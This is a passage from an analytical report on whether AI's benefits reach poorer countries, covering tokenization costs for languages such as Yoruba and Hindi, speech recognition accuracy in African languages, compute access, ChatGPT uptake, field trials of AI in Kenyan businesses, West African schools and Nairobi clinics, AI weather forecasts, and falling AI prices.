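The choice of model matters more for some languages than for others. Relative to English, Wolof takes about the same number of tokens on every model, whereas Hindi takes more than three times as many on Qwen3 as on Gemma 3. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two open-weight models and concluded that open models have the higher premium for languages such as Bengali. Gemma 3 is an exception, since it is open-weight and has the lowest premium for Hindi in Serval's data. An Indian ministry that wants to run its own model can avoid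 most of the premium by choosing the model carefully.

Roy and colleagues found a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba on GPT-4o, higher than for Hindi or Tamil, even though Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet. Its tone marks and dotted letters are probably the reason. The Yoruba figure is rough because it comes from machine translations of 120 short programming lessons, and no Yoruba speaker had fully checked the translations.

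If newer OpenAI models treat Yoruba as GPT-4o did, a service that answers 15,000 questions a day would pay about $4,500 a year for GPT-6 Luna in Yoruba, compared with $1,900 in English. The extra $2,600 is unlikely to stop a health programme, but the difference might with GPT-6 Astra, which would cost about $454,000 a year in Yoruba, compared with $192,000 in English.

The penalty grows in long tasks because many AI agents send the model the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds *n* tokens, the first step sends *n*, the second sends 2*n*, and *N* steps send *n* × *N*(*N* + 1) ÷ 2 in total. If each step adds 5,000 tokens in English, ten steps send 275,000 tokens, and the same task in Yoruba sends about 652,000. The ratio is still 2.37, but the Yoruba speaker pays for about 377,000 extra tokens, 55 times as many as at the first step. Providers can reduce this cost by storing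 the earlier text and charging less to reuse it.

A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. With a limit of 128,000, the English conversation would last 25 steps and the Yoruba one 10 before the model started to lose the beginning. For a tutor helping a student through a long problem, this could matter more than the bill.

Better tokenizers would help, but languages have to share the space in them. Serval trained small tokenizers on mixtures of French and English. Raising the French share of the text from nothing to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further, to three-quarters, made French only 2.3% shorter and English 3.8% longer. A modest share of text in a language therefore achieves most of the gain, but a tokenizer that has to serve hundreds of languages will run short of room. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource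 Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added tokens to an already trained model so that characters which had needed several tokens needed only one. In tests on 12 languages, the model often processed the shortened text in much the same way as the original.

The premium only compares languages within one model. Anthropic's current tokenizer splits the English news documents into about 84,000 tokens, while most others produce 52,000 to 54,000, so comparing two companies' prices per token would mislead a buyer. The premium also does not directly measure quality, though Serval cites research on 16 African languages in which answers were less accurate in languages that a tokenizer split into smaller pieces.

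### How well models understand speech

People who cannot read, or who phone a service like Nia, first need speech recognition that works. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) put the error rate of the best systems at under 6% in English and over 60% in Yoruba, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle*. If errors fell on words at random, a system with a 6% error rate would get every word of a ten-word sentence right 54% of the time (0.94^10). At 60%, it would do so about once in 10,000 sentences. Real errors cluster, so more sentences than that are fully correct. A language model can sometimes guess what the speaker meant despite the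 errors, but at a 60% error rate it often has very little to work with.

The gap varies across African languages and systems. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) tested recognition of spontaneous speech across African languages and found that the best system had an average error rate of 24%. Yoruba was among the languages where accuracy fell most when the test moved from people reading aloud to people talking naturally. In *WaxalNet* (2026), researchers adapted models to spontaneous speech in 19 African languages and got error rates from 11% in Luganda to 69% in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. In every language, a single model trained on all 19 either did better than the separate model or had an error rate at most 2.5 percentage points higher. This could help small languages, because one organisation could maintain one model for all of them.

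The published error rate for Swahili is much lower, at 3.24%, but it comes from recordings of people reading prepared sentences. A farmer on a bad phone line may switch from Swahili to English in the middle of a word, use local slang and correct herself mid-sentence. 林 therefore recommends checking place names, numbers and negations separately. Software with a low overall error rate can still miss the "not" in "the cow is not eating", which reverses the meaning.

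Training on local speech can greatly improve speech recognition. In *WAXAL* (2026), it reduced the error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech model, from 83% to 28% in Lingala. Yet MMS, Meta's model for over a thousand languages, had an error rate of only 15% in Lingala without this training, and slightly more with it. A developer in Kinshasa would have gained more by switching models than by collecting recordings. For Bambara, a language of Mali, UNICEF's *AI in Play* reports that work with local startups on data and training reduced the error rate from 42% to 22%.

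Written language causes problems as well. If a pregnant Malawian woman says that her waters have broken, a model could translate this as she has "thrown away water", according to the Goalkeepers report, as described in The Tribune's *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*. Each English word is a reasonable translation, but a midwife who read the sentence would miss an urgent sign of labour.

Some language problems cost little to fix. In a Nigerian test of 500 posts, news excerpts and speeches, models often labelled Nigerian Pidgin as "mixed English", and one identified it correctly only 11% of the time, compared with 92% for human analysts. Giving three models a paragraph on Pidgin grammar raised their scores from between 20% and 47% to between 90% and 96%, according to *Nigerian AI Researcher Exposes Pidgin Blind Spot in OpenAI, Google* (Okonji, 2026). The researchers still have to confirm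 this on new text, and recognising Pidgin is easier than understanding it. But the result suggests that the models had already learned a good deal about Pidgin, and that a developer in Lagos could make use of that at almost no cost.

### Where the chips are

A midwife's chatbot runs on the provider's chips, but a team training a speech model for her language has to find its own computing power. People therefore need local compute more for adapting and controlling AI than for using it.

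Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins mapped the countries in which the largest cloud companies offer AI chips for rent. They call the countries with chips powerful enough to develop advanced models the "Compute North", and those whose chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". Many other countries have neither. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on this map to argue that a country without local compute is worse placed to build, test and regulate AI. The paper cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of people working on AI in Africa have adequate compute.

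The map covers only public cloud services, so it leaves out machines that belong to universities, governments and private companies. People can also rent chips in other countries. A Kenyan startup can train a model in a data centre in Frankfurt if it has the money and no law requires its data to stay in Kenya. But it has to pay in dollars or euros, so a fall in the shilling can suddenly raise its costs.

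In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Gill, the UN's envoy on digital technology, and Dhar, who heads a foundation, compare two engineers working on harvest forecasts for West Africa. The one in London can test a new idea every half hour, while the one in Lagos may wait days between runs. In a five-day, 40-hour week, the London engineer could try 80 ideas and the Lagos engineer two or three. The example isn't a measurement, but it shows how scarce compute could leave two equally good engineers with very different models. Gill and Dhar add that more chips would not be enough, because a processor in Hyderabad is of little use to a researcher in Accra unless somebody has agreed who may use it, when, and what happens to the data.

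Relying on someone else's compute can also limit what researchers can do with it. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international exercise to test AI agents. Its staff designed tasks about fraud and phishing, translated data into Swahili, and are listed among the report's authors, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for infrastructure had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and two of the projects did not run models at all. Still, a Kenyan regulator who suspects that a chatbot gives bad advice in Swahili would want to repeat the test without first asking for permission or credits.

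### Skills and institutions

In the countries the GSMA surveyed, 83% of mobile internet users go online every day, but many do only one or two things there. Women and rural people tend to do fewer things online than men and urban people. Someone who uses a phone only for WhatsApp has the device, signal and data needed for a chatbot, but may never have had a reason to try one. This is one reason to offer an AI service on WhatsApp, which people already know how to use.

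Professional skill matters more once the advice has consequences. *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa's Development Challenges* (Ezeobi, 2026) describes a case at Penda Health in Kenya, where clinical officer Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old baby with a fever and a runny nose. The clinic's AI tool flagged the baby's high breathing and heart rates. Njeri examined the baby further and ordered screening, which found a heart defect.

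A lot had to be in place for that to happen. Someone had to measure the baby's heart rate and enter it in a digital patient record. The tool works inside that record, so a clinic with paper files would have had no alert. Njeri had to know which examination to do next and when to disagree with the software. There had to be somewhere to send the baby, and the parents had to trust her enough to go. Njeri herself said that AI still needs trained health workers, clinics people can get to and patients who trust them.

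In Rwanda, Bill Gates met Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker who goes from house to house, often without tests, doctors or medicines. He imagines a phone that could help her spot a dangerous pattern of symptoms. It could, but she would have to notice the symptoms and type them in herself, and the nearest screening might be far away. The same software would probably help her less than it helps Njeri, unless someone redesigned it around what she can measure and whom she can call.

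Institutional complements such as record-keeping are the hardest to measure. No published figure for clinics able to use an AI tool is as clear as the figure for people without a signal, and a single national score would hide the difference between Njeri's clinic and one without records. Donors may therefore pay for phones and data, which are easy to measure, and neglect the record-keeping that makes them useful. Peru's laptop programme went wrong in roughly this way, supplying plenty of laptops but changing little about how teachers taught.

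### Who uses AI, and how much permission explains

The World Bank's figures for ChatGPT use in April 2025 let us estimate how much each kind of obstacle matters. About 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with about 0.7% in low-income countries. Multiplying these rates by the share of people online gives about 23.5% of the whole population in high-income countries and 0.16% in low-income countries, a ratio of nearly 150 to 1.

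The next table takes low-income countries and changes one thing at a time.

| Low-income countries in 2025 | Share of all people using ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| As they were | 0.16% |
| If everyone were online, with the same uptake among internet users | 0.7% |
| If uptake among internet users matched high-income countries, with no more people online | 5.8% |
| If both the share online and uptake matched high-income countries | 23.5% |

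Connecting everyone would multiply use by about 4, while raising uptake among those already online to rich-country levels would multiply it by about 36. Use could not rise beyond 23% of the population without connecting more people, but these figures suggest that most of the present gap lies among people who already have some internet access. Their phones may be old or borrowed, the chatbot may understand them badly, or they may not know what it could do for them. Some have probably tried it and found it useless. The World Bank's averages cannot separate these reasons. The exercise also assumes that newly connected people would use ChatGPT as much as those already online, which is too optimistic if they are poorer and less educated.

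Permission can explain only a little of the gap in uptake between low-income and high-income countries. Even if OpenAI had blocked half of the internet users in low-income countries, far more than it did, and all use came from the other half, uptake among those unblocked users would have been only 1.4%, about one-eighteenth of the rate in high-income countries. Blocks on particular models, such as Claude's absence from DR Congo, matter to the hospitals and companies that want those models, but they do not explain why so few Congolese use AI.

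Upper-middle-income countries used ChatGPT less than their incomes would suggest. Uptake among internet users was 0.7% in low-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries and 25% in high-income countries. The most likely explanation is China, if the average includes it, because it was the largest upper-middle-income country and OpenAI does not serve it. If China had half of the group's internet users and none of them used ChatGPT, uptake in the group's other countries would be 11.6%, roughly what one would expect.

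English may also have raised use in the lower-middle-income group, which includes India, Nigeria and Kenya, where many internet users can read it. That would fit the evidence on tokens and speech, but group averages can't prove it. A better test would compare countries with similar incomes and different languages, while controlling for age, education and connection quality.

ChatGPT use is an imperfect measure of who uses AI. It leaves out Chinese users of DeepSeek and Qwen, who don't need OpenAI's permission to use AI. It also leaves out people who get AI's help through another service. For example, a Kenyan woman who texts a question to PROMPTS gets an AI-assisted answer on a phone that can't run the ChatGPT app, but she isn't counted in the ChatGPT figures.

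## Whether use brings benefit: evidence from field trials

Randomised trials like those of Peru's laptops can show whether AI leaves anyone better off, which counts of users cannot. Several teams have now run such trials of AI in businesses, schools and clinics in poorer countries. The help provided with the AI ranged from a WhatsApp contact to weeks of supervised lessons.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

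Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave about half of the entrepreneurs access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, which they had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The others received a standard business guide.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues or profits. But the published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that businesses already doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. If a weak business would earn $100 a month without AI and a strong one $200, these effects would bring their earnings to $90 and $230. The strong business would then earn about 2.6 times as much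 as the weak one, rather than twice as much.

The split seems to come from which suggestions the entrepreneurs followed, rather than from what they asked or what the assistant told them. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes this to the entrepreneurs' judgement. Suppose a tailor asks how to find more customers and is told to cut her prices, advertise, or take orders for school uniforms. If she knows her costs, she may see that a price cut would wipe out her profit and try the uniforms instead, but if she doesn't, she may cut her prices and lose money on every shirt. A cheaper subscription would not supply this kind of judgement, which is one of Sen's personal conversion factors.

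The experiment does not show whether training would have helped the weaker businesses, because no group received any. It also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current model might prompt the tailor for her costs before mentioning prices.

People may also benefit more evenly from AI when the task is narrower. This seemed to be true of people with more and less education in the experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. Participants had a set task to complete on a computer, and those with AI first saw a short tutorial, which about three-quarters of each education group finished. They did not have to choose among several suggestions and wait months to learn whether they had chosen well.

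### Tutoring in schools

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme that provided much more support. In June and July 2024, students aged about 15 in Benin City, Nigeria, practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4 at the time. They could attend twelve 90-minute sessions and worked in pairs in their schools' computer labs. Their teachers, who had three days of training and a guide to each session, supplied an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of giving answers. They then walked around the room to keep the students on topic.

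More students volunteered than the programme could take, so the researchers chose participants by lottery. The winners scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the losers, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to the 59th percentile. They also did better in the school's own exam, which covered the whole year's work. Students at every level gained, but those with higher marks and those from better-off families gained more. For many of the poorer students, the programme was one of the first times they had used a computer.

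These results have two weaknesses. About 64% of the winners took the final test, compared with 50% of the losers, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. De Simone and colleagues tested for this, and the effect remained positive even under cautious assumptions. The more serious weakness is that the effect on the whole test, which also covered computers and AI, falls from 0.31 to 0.16 when one large school is excluded. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and is no particular reason for it to halve. The programme may have worked unusually well at that school.

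The paper projects a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year. The upper figure is the gain per session, 0.031 standard deviations, multiplied by 72 sessions. But nobody attended more than twelve sessions, and students could easily learn less from later sessions than from earlier ones.

The programme offered the lottery's losers no extra lessons in place of the AI sessions, although some attended the sessions anyway, mostly in the first weeks, because teachers did not turn them away. Most winners therefore had more hours of English than most losers, up to 18 extra hours, with a teacher's supervision as well as AI. They would presumably have learned something from 18 hours with a textbook.

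A trial in Sierra Leone avoids this problem. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes eight weeks of maths lessons for 1,763 students in 48 classes. Half of the classes used Gemini in half of their normal lessons, with two students to a device. The other classes had the same number of lessons without it. Teachers in both groups had the same five to six hours of training, so neither extra lesson time nor better-trained teachers can explain the result.

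The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, although the plausible range is 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in the result, but it paid an outside firm to write and run the tests. The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then 3.0 Pro, both much stronger than GPT-4.

Students with higher starting scores still gained more with the stronger model. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in starting score. If that pattern holds across the range, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker students back. They do not expect more accurate models to fix this without changes to the lessons.

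Students can also gain with less supervision. In Ghana, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, gave students a phone for one hour a week during study hall to work alone with Rori, an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp. About 500 students took part in this preliminary study. De Simone and colleagues give the effect as 0.36, larger than the gain in English in Nigeria. This counts against the idea that AI tutoring works only when a teacher guides every session, but it does not show that students are better off without a teacher, because the tests and subjects differ. The Ghanaian students still had a phone, time set aside to use it and software made for teaching.

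The software can provide some of the support itself. De Simone and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye in which AI could harm students' learning when they relied on it too much. Results were better when the researchers running the trial gave the model prompts designed to protect learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, similarly found that American undergraduates who used AI as a tutor kept their gains a week later, while the gains faded for those who had it write for them.

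### Checking clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health, which employs Vyonne Njeri, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI tool, AI Consult, reads their notes during a visit and looks for mistakes. A green mark means it found no problem, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

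Penda had spent years preparing for this. It introduced electronic records in 2017 and later added simple automatic reminders for common conditions, without AI. Within a year, the reminders and other improvements had raised its clinicians' adherence to treatment guidelines to over 90%, compared with 40% nationally. Its first AI tool, in 2024, ran only when clinicians pressed a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically.

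*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the new version, which used GPT-4o. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which also paid for the study.

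The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that doctors found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet among patients who answered a follow-up call, only 4.3% of the group without AI and 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better after eight days, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these errors evidently did little harm in that time, so it would be hard to detect a benefit to patients from any tool that quickly.

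Penda's experience is the best evidence from these trials that support matters. In the first month, clinicians had initial training but little further encouragement, and they left almost as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers tracked how often each clinician left a warning unresolved, and clinicians could see how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the group that could not see the warnings.

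| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction during active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Coaching may not explain all of these improvements. During the first month, Penda also found that the tool was often too slow to be useful and rewrote it to answer in under three seconds. It adjusted the warnings to no longer call for tests its clinics could not do. The clinicians also had more practice by then. The error ranges for the two treatment figures overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain too. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to give everyone the same finished tool and coach only some of them.

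A second trial, focused on patients' health, followed within days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the trial estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to 1 more.

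Clinicians with AI wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. How they prescribed antibiotics for fever and treated high blood pressure did not clearly improve. The model cost 4 cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, so the tool may pay for itself before counting the cost of staff and software.

The result is disappointing, but it does not rule out some benefits. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home the baby with the heart defect. If the baby had seemed well for the next two weeks, this kind of trial would have recorded no failure. Penda's clinics were also already better than most. A weaker clinic would have more errors to prevent, though it might lack the electronic records that the tool depends on.

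Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which newer models surpassed long ago. A better model would probably catch more mistakes, but poor advice was not the main problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings in the 2026 trial and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool. Coaching might have helped, but Agweyu and colleagues did not test this.

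### Which trials show that support matters

The table lists the main trials. In one from Pakistan, 58 doctors took part in a test of diagnostic reasoning, according to LUMS, a university in Lahore. All of them first had 20 hours of training in how to use AI and spot its mistakes.

| Trial | AI | Help that came with it | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues, Kenya | GPT-4 | Instructions to act as a local adviser | Business guide | No detectable average gain |
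| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | GPT-4 | Up to 18 hours of sessions with trained teachers | Normal schooling only | English scores up 0.23 standard deviations |
| Henkel and colleagues, Ghana | Rori | A phone for one hour a week | Normal schooling only | Maths scores up 0.36 |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro | Devices and trained teachers | Normal lessons, teachers with the same training | Maths scores up 0.26 |
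| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | GPT-4o | Training, then coaching and feedback | Same clinics without AI | 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | GPT-4o | A tool built into patient records | Same clinics without AI | No detectable change in treatment failure |
| LUMS, Pakistan | GPT-4o | 20 hours of training | Same training, ordinary online sources | Scores of 71%, against 43% |

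The trials in the table differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether AI helps more when it comes with plenty of support. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had little support and gained nothing on average, while the Nigerian students had a lot and learned more English. But a business is also much harder to improve in a few months than a test score. Comparing these results with Peru's laptops has the same problem, because the laptops came with little help but also had no AI.

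Most of the successful trials show only that a supported programme worked. That is useful to a ministry that wants to copy the whole programme, but it is weak evidence that the support was necessary. The Pakistani doctors might have scored 71% after one hour of training, or without any. To find out, researchers would need to give some people AI alone, some training alone, some both, and some neither. The table shows two invented sets of results from such a trial, in test points.

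| Group | Gain if training adds only its own benefit | Gain if training makes AI more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| AI alone | 2 | 2 |
| Training alone | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 9 |

In the middle column, AI adds 2 points whether or not people have training. In the last column, it adds 2 points without training and 6 with it. A trial that compared only "both" with "neither" would show a benefit in either case, but a donor could not tell from it whether to pay for AI, training or the combination.

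A trial with four groups also has to be large. Suppose *N* people take part and their scores have a variance of σ². If half of them receive a programme, the estimate of its effect has a variance of 4σ² ÷ *N*. If the researchers instead split them into four equal groups and estimate how much training changes the effect of AI, the variance is 16σ² ÷ *N*, so they need four times as many people for the same precision. This may be why so few teams have run such a trial.

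*The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* is the registered plan for a trial in Tanzania with four groups of business owners. One group is offered recorded training, one gets five free calls a month to an AI assistant, one gets both, and one gets neither. The programme was due to run from December 2025 to July 2026, and Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation involved in the trial, gives the sample as 1,200 owners. If the groups are equal, each has about 300 owners, which may be too few to detect anything but a large difference in how well AI works with and without training.

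The training covers business and credit, so the trial will not show whether teaching people to use AI makes it more helpful. Its main planned comparisons also leave out the most useful one for benefit-sharing, between owners who have only the assistant and owners who also have the training. Readers could still estimate this difference roughly from the other results.

Two large farming trials should add to the evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a plan to test Farmer.Chat, an advice service, in 600 Kenyan villages and measure its effect on harvests and income as well as knowledge. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages and includes a group in which the government's agricultural advisers receive training in the same service. Training advisers might achieve more than training farmers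 directly, since each adviser serves many farms and can tell farmers when the software is wrong.

Until such results are available, the case for paying for support rests mostly on Penda's coaching, the Turkish trial's safer prompts, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs who followed the wrong advice. I think this evidence justifies including some support in a programme, but doesn't show how much or what kind.

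### Weather forecasts

Farmers can benefit from AI weather forecasts without using AI themselves, as some in Telangana have. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. The arrival date matters because many farmers sow when the first rains come. If a long dry spell follows, the seedlings die and the farmers must buy more seed, if they can afford it. Text messages work on even the most basic phones, so the forecasts avoid most of the obstacles that keep people from using a chatbot.

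Several developers have released AI weather models openly, and these models need far less computing power to run than to train. But a weather service that downloads one still needs a computer, a reliable connection, good data on current weather to start the forecast from, and somebody who can turn the output into advice for a particular district. For these reasons, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, doubt some people's claim that the models make weather forecasting democratic.

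Observations are the scarcest of these in many poor countries. Most leading AI weather models learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines measurements with the output of an older forecasting model. Measurements keep the record close to what happened where there are many weather stations, but the older model fills the gaps where there are few. ERA5's rainfall figures come mainly from the older model's equations, even where there are many stations. An AI model trained on ERA5 can therefore learn the older model's mistakes as if they were real weather. Researchers have found such errors in temperatures in the Ethiopian highlands and in rainfall over Central Africa.

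The usual method of training penalises a forecasting model for the square of each error, which favours cautious forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 100 millimetres of rain on one of two villages, with an even chance for each. If the model predicts 50 millimetres for both, it is wrong by 50 twice, for a total penalty of 5,000 (50² + 50²). If it predicts 100 for one village and none for the other, the penalty is equally likely to be zero or 20,000, an average of 10,000. The model therefore learns to predict 50 for both, although neither village will get that amount and both might have wanted a warning of a possible flood. Models that produce a range of forecasts with probabilities can avoid some of this.

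Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that this training favours rich regions because they have more data. That seems less convincing for models trained on ERA5, which covers the whole globe, so a forecast for Chad can count as much in training as one for France. The greater difficulty is that the ERA5 data for Chad, which the models are trained to predict, may be wrong.

Mozaffari and colleagues cite research which found that seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries were more accurate than one-day forecasts in poor ones. AI has not closed this gap. Researchers found that the European weather centre's AI model was better overall than its conventional one, but that it improved forecasts most in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Forecasts in poorer regions may therefore improve but still fall further behind those in richer ones.

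New weather stations would help, but they are slow to build, and few companies want to pay for them because the profit is in selling forecasts. A station in Chad would also improve forecasts for its neighbours, which is a good reason to fund it internationally. Mozaffari and colleagues would rather money went to observations than to ever larger computers. They also want developers to weight errors by how many people they affect, so that an error over a city counts for more than one over an empty ocean.

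Even a perfect forecast helps only people who can act on it. Mozaffari and colleagues found almost no rigorous evidence that AI-based early warnings improve outcomes such as health, and they suggest that basic public health services may do more good. Farmers may be better placed to act, because sowing a week later can cost very little. But the number of text messages India sent does not show how many farmers changed their plans or earned more as a result. The ministry could find out at the next monsoon by sending the forecast to every village and having agricultural advisers phone farmers in randomly selected villages. It would also learn whether the advice was worth the cost of the calls.

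## The argument that markets will spread the benefits unaided

India's government sent farmers their monsoon forecasts, but most people who use AI got it straight from a company, with no public programme involved. Dennis and colleagues therefore consider the objection that benefit-sharing may be redundant, because companies and their customers will spread AI widely and quickly anyway. The argument has four premises:

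1. AI is software, so it crosses borders cheaply.
2. The price of any given level of ability falls fast.
3. AI removes some of its own barriers, because it can speak, translate and teach.
4. AI companies want new customers, including in poorer countries.

If all four hold, a public programme will mostly duplicate what companies are already doing, or do it later.

AI has spread to poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Middle-income countries have roughly three-quarters of the world's people, so they were still using it less per person than rich countries.

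Companies also compete hard for customers. By August 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Dennis and colleagues add that many poorer countries are becoming more attractive markets as their populations and incomes grow.

### A chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone

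*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI can get round poor infrastructure. It analyses 40,350 questions that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a chatbot over 17 months. The chatbot passed each question to an OpenAI model, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to answer simply and assume the classroom had few resources. Its makers put it on WhatsApp partly because WhatsApp works better than a website on a weak connection, according to an earlier paper on the project, *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023).

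Björkegren and colleagues then put a sample of the same questions to the local version of Google and loaded the results as a phone would. An average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, and an average AI reply used 0.8. At local data prices, a thousand web pages cost $2.41 to load. A thousand AI replies, including the computing, cost $30.70 in early 2022, $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024. Twenty-five teachers from around the world rated the answers without knowing where they came from, and found inaccurate information in 10% of the AI replies and 31% of the search results.

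This strongly supports the first two premises, but the market did not provide the access unaided. Data for a thousand replies cost the teachers less than a tenth of a cent. Nearly all of the 30 cents was OpenAI's charge for computing, which the project paid. The average teacher asked about 8 questions a month, so computing cost roughly 3 cents per teacher per year at 2024 prices. A ministry or a phone company could easily afford that. A teacher who bought ChatGPT Plus in 2023 would have paid $20 a month, or 52% of monthly GDP per person. Much of the saving therefore came from somebody building a simple service on top of the API.

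The project also gave teachers one to several hours of training, after some in the pilots had struggled to write questions that the chatbot could usefully answer. Even so, the share of teachers using the chatbot fell from 70% in the first month to about 25% in the seventeenth. They may have lost interest or needed it only for certain lessons. Björkegren and colleagues did not measure whether pupils learned more.

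### The price of last year's ability and of this year's best model

How fast AI gets cheaper depends on what one measures. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. On average, the price of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 92% a year.

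Other researchers have reached very different figures. The table adds estimates from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026).

| Source | What it measures | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | Falls to one-thirteenth |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score, among the best-value models | Falls to between one-fifth and one-tenth |
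| Du | Price per token of the cheapest class of models | Falls by about 47% |
| Zhu | List price per token across models on sale, adjusted for ability | Falls by about 40% |
| Du | Price per token of the top models | No clear trend |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the best models on a benchmark | Rises 3 to 18 times |

A made-up example shows how most of these can be true together. A company sells a strong model for $10 and a weak one for $1. A year later, its new $1 model is as good as the old $10 one, and its new strong model is better but costs $12. Buyers content with last year's best now pay a tenth as much, while those who need the current best pay 20% more. Zhu's estimate falls between these extremes because it covers the whole range of models, including many that a careful buyer would avoid.

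Zhu also found that list prices, adjusted for ability, did not fall between January and July 2026. But list prices do not reflect discounts or the savings from switching to a cheaper model. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported figures from the finance company Ramp showing that the effective price firms paid per token fell 41% between March and September. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) noted that several public price indices had also dropped sharply by October.

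Investors may be paying for some of these price falls. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so prices could rise if investors' money ran out.

 

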